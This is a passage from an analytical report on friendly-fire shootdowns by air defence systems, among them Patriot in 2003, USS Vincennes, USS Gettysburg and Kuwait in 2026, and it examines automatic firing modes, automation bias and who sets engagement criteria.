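The Ministry of Defence puts the shootdown at 23:48 on 22 March, which was 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait, so some accounts use the first date and others, including FlightGlobal (2004), use the second. A month after the event, UPI (2003) gave the date as 24 March, which matches neither.

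The battery's mode is less clear. The RAF board says the crew considered whether to engage and then launched, which suggests semi-automatic mode. Hawley implies automatic mode. He writes that the precaution commanders took after the Tornado loss let batteries remain in automatic, and he traces both shootdowns to the Army's decision to start using that mode. FlightGlobal reports that the battery was in "autonomous mode", but the RAF's summary uses "autonomous" to mean that the battery was operating apart from its headquarters, not that it fired by itself.

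The RAF board's account deserves more weight because the board had witness statements from American personnel, while Hawley was describing how Patriot units generally operated. But neither source gives the switch setting. A crew in automatic mode that watched the track for a minute and let the launch go ahead could also say it decided to engage.

The time available is also disputed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives the crew less than 10 seconds. Hawley uses the Tornado to illustrate how little time ballistic missiles leave, although the crew thought it faced a different kind of weapon. The two figures may also be measured from different moments, because detecting a track and querying its IFF take up part of the RAF's minute before the final choice. The crew had time to recheck the track's speed and altitude if the RAF's figure is right, but could do little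 except accept or reject the label on the screen if Hawley's is.

### The F-16 that fired first

One or two days after the Tornado was shot down (accounts differ), an F-16 pilot learned that a radar had targeted his aircraft. He assumed the radar was Iraqi and fired a missile at it, but the missile hit a Patriot battery. UPI reported that the attack disabled the battery. In an account reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter traveling with the unit, recalled seeing a white flash and thinking the Iraqis were firing mortars.

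The Patriot battery did not fire, so its firing rule was not at fault. But the pilot made much the same error as the Patriot crews. He had one sensor reading that fitted a hostile pattern and little time to find out more. The reading came from an American radar, so the coalition's own defenses had created the apparent threat.

### The F/A-18 and the order to get ready

After the Tornado loss, Patriot units left automatic mode on but put their launchers on standby, which prevented them from firing. Hawley believes commanders wanted a second look at each threat before permitting a launch. However, combining standby with automatic mode had a side effect.

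| Firing mode | Launchers | When a track meets the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Standby | Nothing can launch |
| Semi-automatic | Ready | The battery waits for an operator's approval |
| Automatic | Standby | Nothing can launch |
| Automatic | Ready | The battery fires unless an operator stops it |

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s near Karbala, in central Iraq, back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Patriot screens showed a ballistic missile. At the battalion command post, the tactical director, the officer in charge of the engagement, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he only wanted them prepared to fire. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and a track already met the criteria. Readying the launchers met the last condition for firing, and the first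 available launcher fired.

Hawley thinks the director either did not know the batteries' mode or forgot it under pressure. The director's order would have been harmless in semi-automatic mode, where the next step is a request for approval. The Aegis crew at Dahlgren knew that turning their firing key would release the shot, but the Patriot officer meant only to prepare when he took the same kind of step.

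Unnamed Army sources cited in *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) gave a partly similar account. They too described an order to bring the launchers up, which set off an automated launch of two missiles. They said the screen showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery's own position. An operator could have opened a display showing whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the missiles launched before anyone had checked it.

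Central Command described a more ordinary chain of human error, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and told the command post, which designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front made the same mistake and concluded that the battery itself was the target. Each report made the operators at all three places more confident. The command post then ordered two missiles launched.

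The word "ordered" may refer to the effect of the tactical director's instruction rather than its wording. Hawley and Riggs better explain how a launch could follow so quickly, but neither was in the control station, and the most detailed information comes from Riggs's anonymous sources. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working, which made an exact reconstruction nearly impossible.

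The reports that reassured the operators were also weaker evidence than they seemed. Patriot batteries use the same kind of radar and software, so two of them can make the same error. The speed display or a radar plane could have given the crews a different kind of evidence.

Accounts also differ on blame. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. But Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. These accounts could both be true if senior officers rejected the board's recommendation.

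### Was there a missile on the screen, or only a jet?

In his 2017 account, Hawley attributes the missile track to electromagnetic interference. In this version, the software created a track where no object existed, rather than mistaking White's jet for a missile. The interceptor, a PAC-3 missile with its own radar seeker, flew toward the false track, searched for a target and found the F/A-18 nearby.

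Central Command and Hawley's own 2007 report instead say that Patriot misclassified the aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, also says that Patriot classified the jet as a ballistic missile, but warns that the data are often too limited to establish exact causes.

The two explanations call for different remedies. Better classification criteria or a better IFF system could protect a misclassified jet, but they might not help against a false track, because no aircraft is at that position to answer a query. To prevent that error, engineers would have to find the source of the interference, or the crew would need another sensor to confirm that something was there.

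Interference can produce a false track because a radar measures distance by timing the echo of its own pulse. If it receives another radar's pulse and treats it as an echo, it calculates a position for an object that does not exist. Many Patriot radars were operating in and around Kuwait. John Pike, of the research group GlobalSecurity.org, suggested to Riggs that each radar was reporting a separate track and that the computers could not sort out so much input. His explanation is plausible, but he offered no radar recordings to test it.

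The evidence that false tracks were common is stronger. Riggs saw them himself while with a Patriot unit before the invasion. Once, an employee of Raytheon, which makes Patriot, burst into the operations center shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly fired at a Navy F/A-18. Officers reported the problem to higher command daily. Raytheon's trainer could not make the system reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practice recognizing them.

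An internal Army document that Riggs quotes shows that a battery in Jordan had also seen false missile tracks before the war, but nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had told Congress about problems with Patriot's performance in the 1991 war, told Riggs that the Army's Patriot organization had a long history of failing to fix or admit such problems. The unshared warning supports his claim but does not identify the technical fault.

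Riggs's sources also described two occasions when crews did not act on the error. About 100 miles south of the battery that fired, another crew's screen reclassified White's companion aircraft from an unknown object to a ballistic missile. The crew had orders to launch but had more time, so they examined the flight data and held their fire. The next day, the display at the battery that had shot down White's jet showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command post and had authority to shoot, but its officers distrusted the display and did not fire. The sources believed these tracks were friendly aircraft. If their account is accurate, operators could catch the fault when they had time to check the data or a recent reason to doubt the display.

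### A "substantial success" with two shootdowns

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defense a "substantial success". Patriot batteries fired at all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened their assigned areas. The board counted eight interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

That record covers only the missiles that Patriot crews fired at. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* quotes a Central Command spokesperson saying that crews did not engage six others because of where they were likely to land. A fuller count by the Arms Control Association lists 14 Iraqi missiles that Patriot did not engage. Four were out of range, and one exploded shortly after launch. Officials gave no explanation for the other nine. Patriot also shot down no Iraqi cruise missiles, which are harder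 to track and easier to confuse with aircraft. The board's verdict therefore holds for short-range ballistic missiles heading for defended areas.

Two of the eleven engagements by American Patriot units were fratricides, a rate of 18 percent that the Hawley report of 2007 calls unacceptable. That rate indicates how far a decision to fire could be trusted. The risk to a pilot on any one flight was much lower, about one in 20,000, because the coalition flew some 41,000 sorties. The board's explanation for the losses was that about 60 Patriot units, watching so many flights, observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare fault was likely to occur.

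It identified three shortfalls:

- Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly. The same weakness had appeared in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a lasting fix.
- Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar planes did not reliably share and match their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- The operating protocol was largely automatic and the Army had trained operators to trust it. This suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for each missile engaged.

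The board recommended fixing Mode 4, creating safe return corridors for aircraft and giving operators more control over a battery's main actions. The first two measures are sensible, but the third is less certain to work because people took part in both shootdowns and accepted what the system showed them. Hawley warns that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. The board also expected future wars to combine missile and air attacks, so a commander could not simply choose more automation for one kind of war and less for another.

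### Who could have changed the criteria?

The RAF board established that the criteria were too broad, but its summary does not explain why nobody had narrowed them before the Tornado's return flight. McCarthy's MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), examines that question using a method by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. At each level of an organization, the analyst identifies which dangerous condition people there should have prevented, what they knew and why their controls failed.

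He found that the battery's crew relied solely on Mode 4 to identify friendly aircraft. The crew could have entered narrower trigger criteria by hand, through the tables on its displays, but the battalion never told it to. The missing data link made it harder to send such settings, but an officer could have read them over the radio relay well before any engagement. The relay would have been too slow for asking about the Tornado after its symbol appeared.

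The air command had published speeds and heights for approaching Ali Al Salem without taking account of where the Patriot batteries were. The Tornado followed them. McCarthy describes its approach as a combat landing, in which a pilot stays high until close to the base and then dives steeply toward the runway. The air command had thus instructed pilots to fly a profile that the Patriot software treated as a missile. The land command had liaison officers who should have connected the air command with the batteries, but the battery still received no full air picture.

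McCarthy also found that if the technicians who load an aircraft's IFF codes test them against the same list, the test can show that the equipment works but not that the list is correct. He recommended checking every IFF mode before takeoff and again in flight.

His analysis relies mainly on the published British and American findings, which he acknowledges do not explain why the liaison failed. It is therefore better evidence of where someone could have intervened than of why particular officers did not. His most practical advice is for the Army to reconsider whether a battery should work alone, with a single means of identification, where friendly aircraft greatly outnumber threats. The Army had accepted that arrangement because ground troops needed protection from missiles. A commander could have kept that protection while narrowing the criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which threatened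 the battery's radar rather than those troops.

### What the Army changed

The first response came from the Air Force, which had operational control of the Army's Patriot units. After the F/A-18 loss, it barred them from firing, even in self-defense, without specific permission from an Air Force controller. Hawley thinks this effectively removed Patriot from the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a battery to request permission. No more missiles came, so the arrangement was never tested against them in Iraq. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

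The Army then revised Patriot's software and tried out a Fire Coordination Center at the battalion command post. The Hawley report compares the center to the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser. It was meant to move the firing decision from two people in a truck to a larger team with a better view of the airspace, if that team could still decide in time. The Army also added cases like those of 2003 to its training and taught operators to question the system's labels.

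In a 2006 operational test of the new software, simulated fratricides, dropped tracks and lost network connections of the kind seen in 2003 were still too frequent. Hawley, whose team took part in the evaluation, blamed much of this on poor preparation of the soldiers in the test. The results are therefore only weak evidence against the software, but stronger evidence that the Army had not yet prepared the crews that the new arrangement needed. The request to release the software nevertheless described the system as sound and mostly omitted the human problems.

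Later losses of friendly aircraft do not show whether the changes worked. Defense Mirror's *Kuwaiti Air Defense Shoots Down Three U.S. F-15E Jets in “Friendly Fire”* links to a report that Ukraine was investigating whether friendly fire had downed an F-16 it lost in 2024. The investigation alone does not establish that a Patriot battery shot the aircraft down by mistake.

Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait in March 2026. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed this to Kuwaiti air defenses, with the cause still under investigation, and many people suspected a ground battery. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* later cited a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti fighter had shot them down.

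The best public evidence on the changes is still Hawley's account of the Army's own tests. In 2017 he credited the Army with accepting that Patriot can be wrong and adding oversight to firing decisions. But he wrote that training was not much longer, and routine postings still moved soldiers out of the control station before they became expert. Errors like those of 2003 kept occurring in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script and operators faced a situation they had not been trained for.

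## How well do people perform when they supervise the machine, and when they decide themselves?

A person who supervises an automatic defense has to notice a rare error and stop it within seconds. This is hard because attention fades when little happens and people rely too heavily on a machine that is usually right. A crew that decides for itself has both weaknesses and can also misread good data, as the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes did in 1988 when it shot down an airliner.

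### Fading attention and misplaced trust

Psychologists call the loss of attention during a long, uneventful watch the decline of vigilance. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied it in the 1940s because radar operators on patrol aircraft were missing submarines. His volunteers watched a hand move around a blank dial and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. The supervisor of an automated defense system has a similar job, but the event they are watching for may happen only once in several months.

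Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automation. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish two kinds of error it causes. Operators make an error of commission when they approve a shot at an airliner because the screen shows a missile, and an error of omission when they overlook a real missile because no alarm sounded. People can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

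Better software can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Even so, the software and supervisor together may make fewer mistakes. For example, if software misidentifies 10 in every 1,000 tracks and the supervisor catches half of those errors, five remain. If an upgrade cuts the software's errors to one in 1,000 and the supervisor, now more trusting, catches only a tenth of them, about one in 1,000 remains.

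### What experiments have found

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point a survey with a target identification task. Each cadet made a first identification, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had done the same task and were similar in age and education. The cadets showed less automation bias and trusted the algorithm more appropriately.

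This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how a crew would perform under attack. The cadets faced no incoming missile, and the survey took a median of 12 minutes, which is too short to measure how attention fades over a watch. Fewer than half of those invited completed it. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training in military decisions and AI probably helped the cadets, but acknowledge they cannot prove it.

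Studies outside the military also suggest that experts resist automation bias better than laypeople. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks like their own work, and all four studies that found no bias were of this kind. Online workers are thus a poor model for a missile crew, but so are experts with time to check a recommendation, because an air defense operator may have only seconds and no second source to check against.

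None of these experiments put a trained crew in front of a radar picture for hours and then inserted a false track. In the Army's Patriot tests, which came closer to these conditions, crews did badly when events did not go as expected.

### Consent, veto and silence

In semi-automatic mode the system acts only if a person approves, while in automatic mode it acts unless a person vetoes. The results differ only when the person gives no clear answer in time.

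In an invented example, a machine proposes 100 shots at harmless aircraft. The operators approve 60, reject 20 and don't answer the other 20 in time. It also proposes 100 shots at real missiles, of which they approve 80, reject 5 and leave 15 unanswered.

| Proposals | Shots under consent | Shots under veto |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at harmless aircraft | 60 | 80 |
| 100 at real missiles | 80 | 95 |

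The veto design stops 15 more missiles and hits 20 more harmless aircraft. When people have less time to answer, they leave more proposals unanswered, and both differences grow. Which design is better depends on how many of the machine's proposals are wrong.

The example assumes that people give the same answers under both designs, but they may not. Kahn and colleagues note that people usually blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. If operators therefore fear blame more for acting than for not acting, unsure ones will tend to do nothing, and doubtful cases will tend to end in the default outcome of whichever design is used.

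An operator's silence can also have several causes, and a weapon in automatic mode fires whatever the cause. In *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024), 400 people watched simulated drones get into difficulty and had seven seconds to choose a solution. The researchers asked those who ran out of time why, and the possible answers included too little time, no suitable option and a technical fault.

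### What a few seconds allow

In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025), drivers took no more than 3.5 seconds on average to decide whether to follow an automated car's suggestion. When a missile nearly hit the USS Gravely, the supervisor of the ship's gun had about six seconds, which on this evidence is enough for a simple yes or no. But a driver can check the suggestion by looking at the road, while an operator in a windowless control room usually sees only what the sensors and software supply.

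Experiments with drones often give people more warning. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an alarm sounded ten seconds before the video stopped, and participants then had up to seven seconds to choose one of the available actions or reject them all. They had up to 17 seconds in total and no other task to do during that time.

A veto window of a few seconds can therefore be enough when the operator already has a reason to object. A sailor who knows that a friendly helicopter is about to land from the north can stop a shot in that direction almost at once, but does not have time to query an unknown aircraft again, or to call another ship and wait for a reply. The veto relies on what people knew before the alarm, so it depends heavily on how well the crew has followed the traffic around the ship.

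Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to measure how much a person contributes. Their model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. In simplified form, the human share of causal responsibility is

responsibility = H(outcome, given the machine's information) / H(outcome),

where H stands for entropy. If the operator always follows the machine, anyone who knows the machine's recommendation also knows the outcome, and the human share is zero. Suppose instead that the machine recommends firing in half of all cases and the operator departs from its advice 1 percent of the time, equally often in each direction. The share is then about 8 percent. At 5 percent it is about 29 percent.

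Douer and Meyer conclude that the human share of influence is often low even when designers assign major functions to the person, so a policy of keeping humans in the loop can be misleading. They also warn that the person may still be blamed legally and morally when the system fails. Their measure captures influence rather than good judgment, so an operator who overruled the machine at random would score higher than one who correctly agreed with it every time. It also leaves out time, which is the main constraint in air defense.

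### USS Vincennes, 1988

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) records that the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire on Iran Air Flight 655 and that his crew pressed the buttons. People sometimes wrongly cite the loss of the flight as a case in which Aegis, left in automatic mode, killed civilians.

On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes entered Iranian waters while fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. An Iran Air Airbus with about 290 people on board took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The Vincennes shot it down as it climbed within its assigned air corridor, killing everyone on board.

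The investigators recovered the ship's data tapes and compared them with what the crew remembered. All times are Greenwich time.

| Time | What Aegis recorded | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Track at 87 km, just after takeoff, sending civilian IFF code 6760 | An operator labeled it "unknown assumed enemy", as standing orders required |
| 06:50 | 63 km away, at 1,900 m; code 6760 only | An operator reported a military IFF code and a possible F-14 fighter |
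| 06:51 | 54 km away, at 2,100 m | The crew reported an approaching F-14; one officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft |
| 06:53 | 30 km away, at 3,400 m and climbing | Late in this minute, an operator began to report that it was descending |
| 06:54:05 | About 22 km away, at 3,800 m | The captain turned the firing key |
| 06:54:19 | 19 km away, at 3,900 m | An operator pressed the button that authorized firing |
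| 06:54:22 | 19 km away, at 3,900 m | The first missile launched |
| 06:54:43 | 15 km away, at 4,100 m | The missile hit |

The crew also had trouble with the manual sequence. One operator pressed the button requesting a guidance radar more than 20 times because the officer coordinating air defense had not completed the authorization. That officer repeatedly pressed the wrong button and got a prompt to select a weapon. He pressed the right one three seconds after the captain turned the key. One of the ship's two Phalanx guns was out of order, and the other was set to hold fire.

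The misidentification of the Airbus as an F-14 began with a stray signal. The operator's IFF (identification friend or foe) equipment accepted replies only from a chosen distance, and this window did not automatically follow the aircraft he was tracking. He selected the Airbus as it departed Bandar Abbas, but did not move the window away from the airport for almost 90 seconds. The equipment picked up a code that Iranian F-14s used. The investigators thought it had probably come from a military aircraft on the ground at the airport, and that atmospheric conditions had carried the signal unusually far.

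According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, an officer had a sailor check the airline schedule, but the sailor did not find the flight. The room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and the flight was late.

After that, people interpreted new information to fit their belief that the aircraft was an F-14. The operator who reported that it was descending had a display that showed it climbing. A psychiatrist and a physiologist whom the investigators consulted suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts data to match what he expects. The captain's main adviser on air defense had the same information on his console but did not check it. He later told the investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he trusted. The captain was busy with the gunboats,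 and the large screens he used could not show altitude.

Two sailors on the frigate USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, correctly judged the aircraft to be a civilian flight. They recalled telling the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, but he did not remember hearing it. The captain of the Sides decided that the aircraft was no threat to his own ship and turned his attention elsewhere. The sailors' information might have corrected the mistake aboard the Vincennes, but it never reached the man with the firing key.

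The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the captain would probably have fired anyway, because an unidentified aircraft from a military airfield was closing on the ship and ignoring its warnings. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. The timing gives Crist's view some support. Captain Rogers had planned to shoot when the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles, but he held his fire at that point and decided to shoot within 20 to 30 seconds of the first report of a descent. However, the aircraft was also getting too close for his missiles to work well.

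The investigators concluded that if Rogers had used only the information from the ship's computer system, he might not have fired. Aegis recorded the aircraft's civilian code and climb correctly, but Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify the type of aircraft. The crew had to work that out, and the people who mattered most did not look at the relevant numbers. The official findings do not support the claim by Kahn and colleagues that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this.

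Whether an automatic mode would have spared the Airbus depends on the rule it followed. One of the ship's doctrine statements labeled fast, high tracks as enemy, but only above 1,150 knots, and the Airbus was flying at about 380. A rule against sea-skimming missiles would also have excluded it. A broad rule against aircraft might not have, because the track was already labeled "unknown assumed enemy", was heading for the ship, and was moving at a speed typical of Iranian F-14s on patrol, which flew at 350 to 400 knots. The computer's accurate altitude reading would have helped only if someone had written a rule that used it.

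### USS Gettysburg, 2024

The crew of the Vincennes misreported good data from their computer, whereas the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg made their mistake with poor data. At about two in the morning on 22 December 2024, the Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew had mistaken the first jet for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. Its two aviators ejected before the ship's missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind another jet, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

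Two systems that should have marked the jets as friendly were unreliable. The ship's IFF equipment had been failing intermittently, sometimes showing old information or matching replies to the wrong tracks or to none. Air Force Times reports that Link 16, the data link over which ships and aircraft share their positions, had failed for about three hours that evening. The watch had changed while the jets were returning, and the new operators did not know the IFF was faulty, according to The Washington Times (2025). They believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets appeared as "unknown".

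This is an ordinary case of automation bias. A missing IFF reply is a reason for suspicion if the equipment works, but it means very little otherwise. The sailors treated the missing reply as suspicious because nobody had told them to discount it.

Other safeguards were also weak that night. The Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead was having radar problems. The ship had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had not helped plan that day's strikes on Yemen.

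After the first launch, somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, whose job included stopping a mistaken engagement, gave no order to cancel it or cease fire for almost five minutes. The two launches came within about a minute of each other, so an immediate order might have stopped only the second. Still, the delay shows that a person with a veto may fail to use it promptly, even with far more than six seconds to act and a plea from the people under fire.

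The Navy's investigators judged the ship's captain by everything he could have known, including the faults he could have understood and allowed for, and found his decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent". The Vincennes investigators had asked what that ship's captain reasonably believed based on the information his crew gave him, and they called his conduct prudent. The verdicts therefore differ partly because the investigators used different standards, and a count of "human errors" in air defense would also depend on the standard used.

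U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning sailors did not challenge one another's mistakes firmly enough. The summary does not mention the faulty equipment. But the Navy found that the IFF problem affected other ships, and a senior officer told reporters that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident to correct faults in Aegis. Retraining alone would not have fixed the misleading screens on those ships.

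An automatic mode would not have solved this problem either. The jets were listed as unknown and their IFF replies were missing, so a rule would have had to distinguish them from cruise missiles by speed, height and course alone. The Navy has not published figures showing whether Aegis could have done so that night.

### Kuwait, Tehran and the Strait of Hormuz

The loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait on the morning of 2 March 2026, local time, may not have involved an automatic trigger. All six aviators survived. The Wall Street Journal reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down all three jets, but Binnie (2026) notes in *Iran conflict 2026* that nobody had corroborated the report. In June, men who appeared on Iranian state television as fighter pilots said that their low-level raid on an American base in Kuwait had caused the confusion, though Iran has an obvious interest in that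 story.

*Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported in September that Congressional Research Service figures count the three jets as friendly-fire losses, but this doesn't establish who fired or why. Early accounts of such events deserve caution. In 1988 Crowe first told the public that Flight 655 was diving and outside its normal air corridor. The investigation found both claims to be false, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. A person, like a firing rule, can repeat an error when no new information corrects it. If the report about Kuwait is right, one pilot made the same misidentification three times.

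In a similar case that is still under investigation, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 after what CENTCOM called "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. It is unclear whether anything hit the jet (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*).

Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shows how a required approval can fail. On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian crew shot down the airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Bode and Watts identify the weapon as a Tor-M1, a short-range air defense system. Iranian investigators said that the crew had not realigned its radar correctly after moving it, so the airliner seemed to approach from the wrong direction. They said the operator could not reach his command center and fired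 without the required permission. Iran had reason to confine the blame to one crew, but even by its account, having a human operator and a rule requiring higher approval did not prevent the launch.

### Why nobody can rank people against automatic modes

The cases show only that faulty identification data can mislead both people and machines. On the Gettysburg, an automatic rule would have started from the same missing IFF replies as the sailors did. People can add information that the software lacks, but they can also discard correct information, as on the Vincennes. Individual cases can support arguments for or against human supervision. Patriot crews accepted false labels on their screens in 2003, while the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov rejected a computer's false warning of a missile attack in 1983.

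To compare how well crews perform when they supervise the machine and when they decide themselves, a navy would need to know how many mistakes they made in each role and how many chances they had to make one. Investigators write long reports about the airliner that a crew shot down, but nobody publishes a count of the airliners that crews correctly left alone, or of the harmless tracks that passed an Aegis ship in automatic mode.

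If a system makes no mistakes in *n* independent encounters, we can be 95 percent confident only that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that a crew or an automatic mode wrongly fires at fewer than one harmless aircraft in 10,000, a navy would therefore need about 30,000 encounters without an error. Comparing records from ordinary operations would also be misleading. Commanders tend to choose automatic modes for heavy missile attacks and keep people in charge when many friendly aircraft are nearby, so a higher error rate in one mode could reflect harder conditions.

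A navy could make a fairer comparison in simulators by giving the same tracks, with the same faulty IFF, to crews in semi-automatic mode and to ships in automatic mode. It would have to run some sessions for hours with nothing happening, and keep the crews from knowing when the false track would appear.

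## Who sets the triggers, and under what rules?

Several people set an air defense system's trigger. Engineers write the criteria for recognizing a missile, and intelligence staff describe the enemy's weapons. A regional commander decides when units may shoot, a ship's captain or battery commander activates a mode, and an operator turns the last switch. National policies and international law also apply, but they mostly cover how a government develops and approves a weapon, and much less how a unit sets it on a given day.

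### Five layers of settings

Armed forces do not publish how long each kind of change takes, so the speeds in this table are rough.

| Who | What they can change | How fast | What they can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers and the contractor | Classification criteria; which fields a firing rule can contain | Months to years | Test results and recordings, but not the airspace where a crew will use the system |
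| Intelligence staff | The threat library | Days to months | Enemy weapons, but few details of friendly flights |
| Theater air defense commander | Rules of engagement and weapons control status | Minutes to a day | The widest picture of the air, but seldom each unit's modes and criteria |
| Ship's captain or battery commander | Which rules and modes are active; some criteria | Seconds to activate a rule, weeks or more to write and test one | The unit's own settings, but not how the software assigns every identity |
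| Operator | The last switch, the veto, the identity of a track | Seconds | The label on the screen, but rarely the criteria behind it |

The engineers' choices last longest, and the engineer who writes a criterion may retire before a crew first uses it in a war. The Army was still testing revised Patriot software three years after the 2003 shootdowns, and one engineer traced the logic of Patriot's automatic mode to a nuclear defense of the 1970s.

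A threat library is a file that describes how known enemy weapons fly and what signals they emit, and the software compares tracks with it. Suppose a library holds three missiles that dive at 250 to 400, 400 to 700, and 700 to 1,200 meters per second. A criterion that covers all three starts at 250, a speed many jets can reach. If the enemy owns only the fastest missile, the staff can raise the lower limit to 700 and exclude nearly every friendly aircraft returning home. They have little incentive to do so, because their job is to make sure the system recognizes enemy missiles, and somebody else plans the friendly flights. The missile criteria of 2003 were too broad in this way because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world.

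The theater air defense commander, often an air force general, sets a weapons control status for a whole region. American and NATO forces use three:

- **Weapons free:** units may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly.
- **Weapons tight:** units may fire only at tracks they have identified as hostile.
- **Weapons hold:** units may fire only in self-defense or on a direct order.

Changing the weapons control status is the fastest way to restrain many units at once, because it takes only a single message. But its effect depends on how other people and their software identify each object. "Weapons tight" does not protect a friendly jet once a computer has labeled it a missile. "Weapons hold" still allows self-defense, which was the Patriot crew's reason for shooting down the Tornado.

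Captains and battery commanders know their own settings best, and an Aegis captain approves every doctrine statement the ship carries. They have more trouble seeing how other people's orders change the inputs to those statements. In 1988, standing orders required an operator on the USS Vincennes to label the departing Airbus "unknown assumed enemy". If the ship had been running a firing rule with that label as a condition, whoever wrote the standing orders would have helped to meet the condition, perhaps without knowing the rule existed.

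Operators can act fastest, changing a track's identity or vetoing a shot within seconds, but they know the least about why a setting was chosen. The new watch on the USS Gettysburg did not even know that its IFF was faulty.

Precautions at two layers can also undermine each other, as the standby order and the automatic mode did before the F/A-18 shootdown. Anyone who could see both the launcher settings and the batteries' firing mode would have known that readying the launchers would release a missile. Stock exchanges have a simpler arrangement, in which they and their regulator jointly set and publish the thresholds for trading halts.

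### Systems sold abroad

When a country buys an air defense system, its own officers normally choose the modes and write the rules of engagement, while the seller's engineers control the software. Both governments may contribute to the threat library, since the buyer knows the local airspace and the seller usually has wider intelligence on missiles. Their agreements are mostly secret, so outsiders cannot tell who may narrow a particular criterion or how long the buyer must wait for a change. IFF creates another dependency, because an allied aircraft can answer a foreign battery's coded query only if both have compatible equipment and current codes.

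American policy on autonomous weapons covers exports in a few lines. The Pentagon approves sales under its existing procedures for technology security and foreign disclosure, which are meant to protect American secrets. The policy does not require anyone to check how the buyer's crews will set the trigger, and its test of human judgment applies only to American forces.

The loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026 shows why this matters to the seller. American investigators can examine the aircraft and the codes they carried, but they need Kuwait's help to learn what its personnel saw and what orders they had. In June 2026, according to his office, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether the Pentagon had assessed the risk that adversaries might deliberately cause or exploit accidents with autonomous weapons. Such accidents could persuade allies to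 withdraw American basing and overflight rights.

### The American test of human judgment

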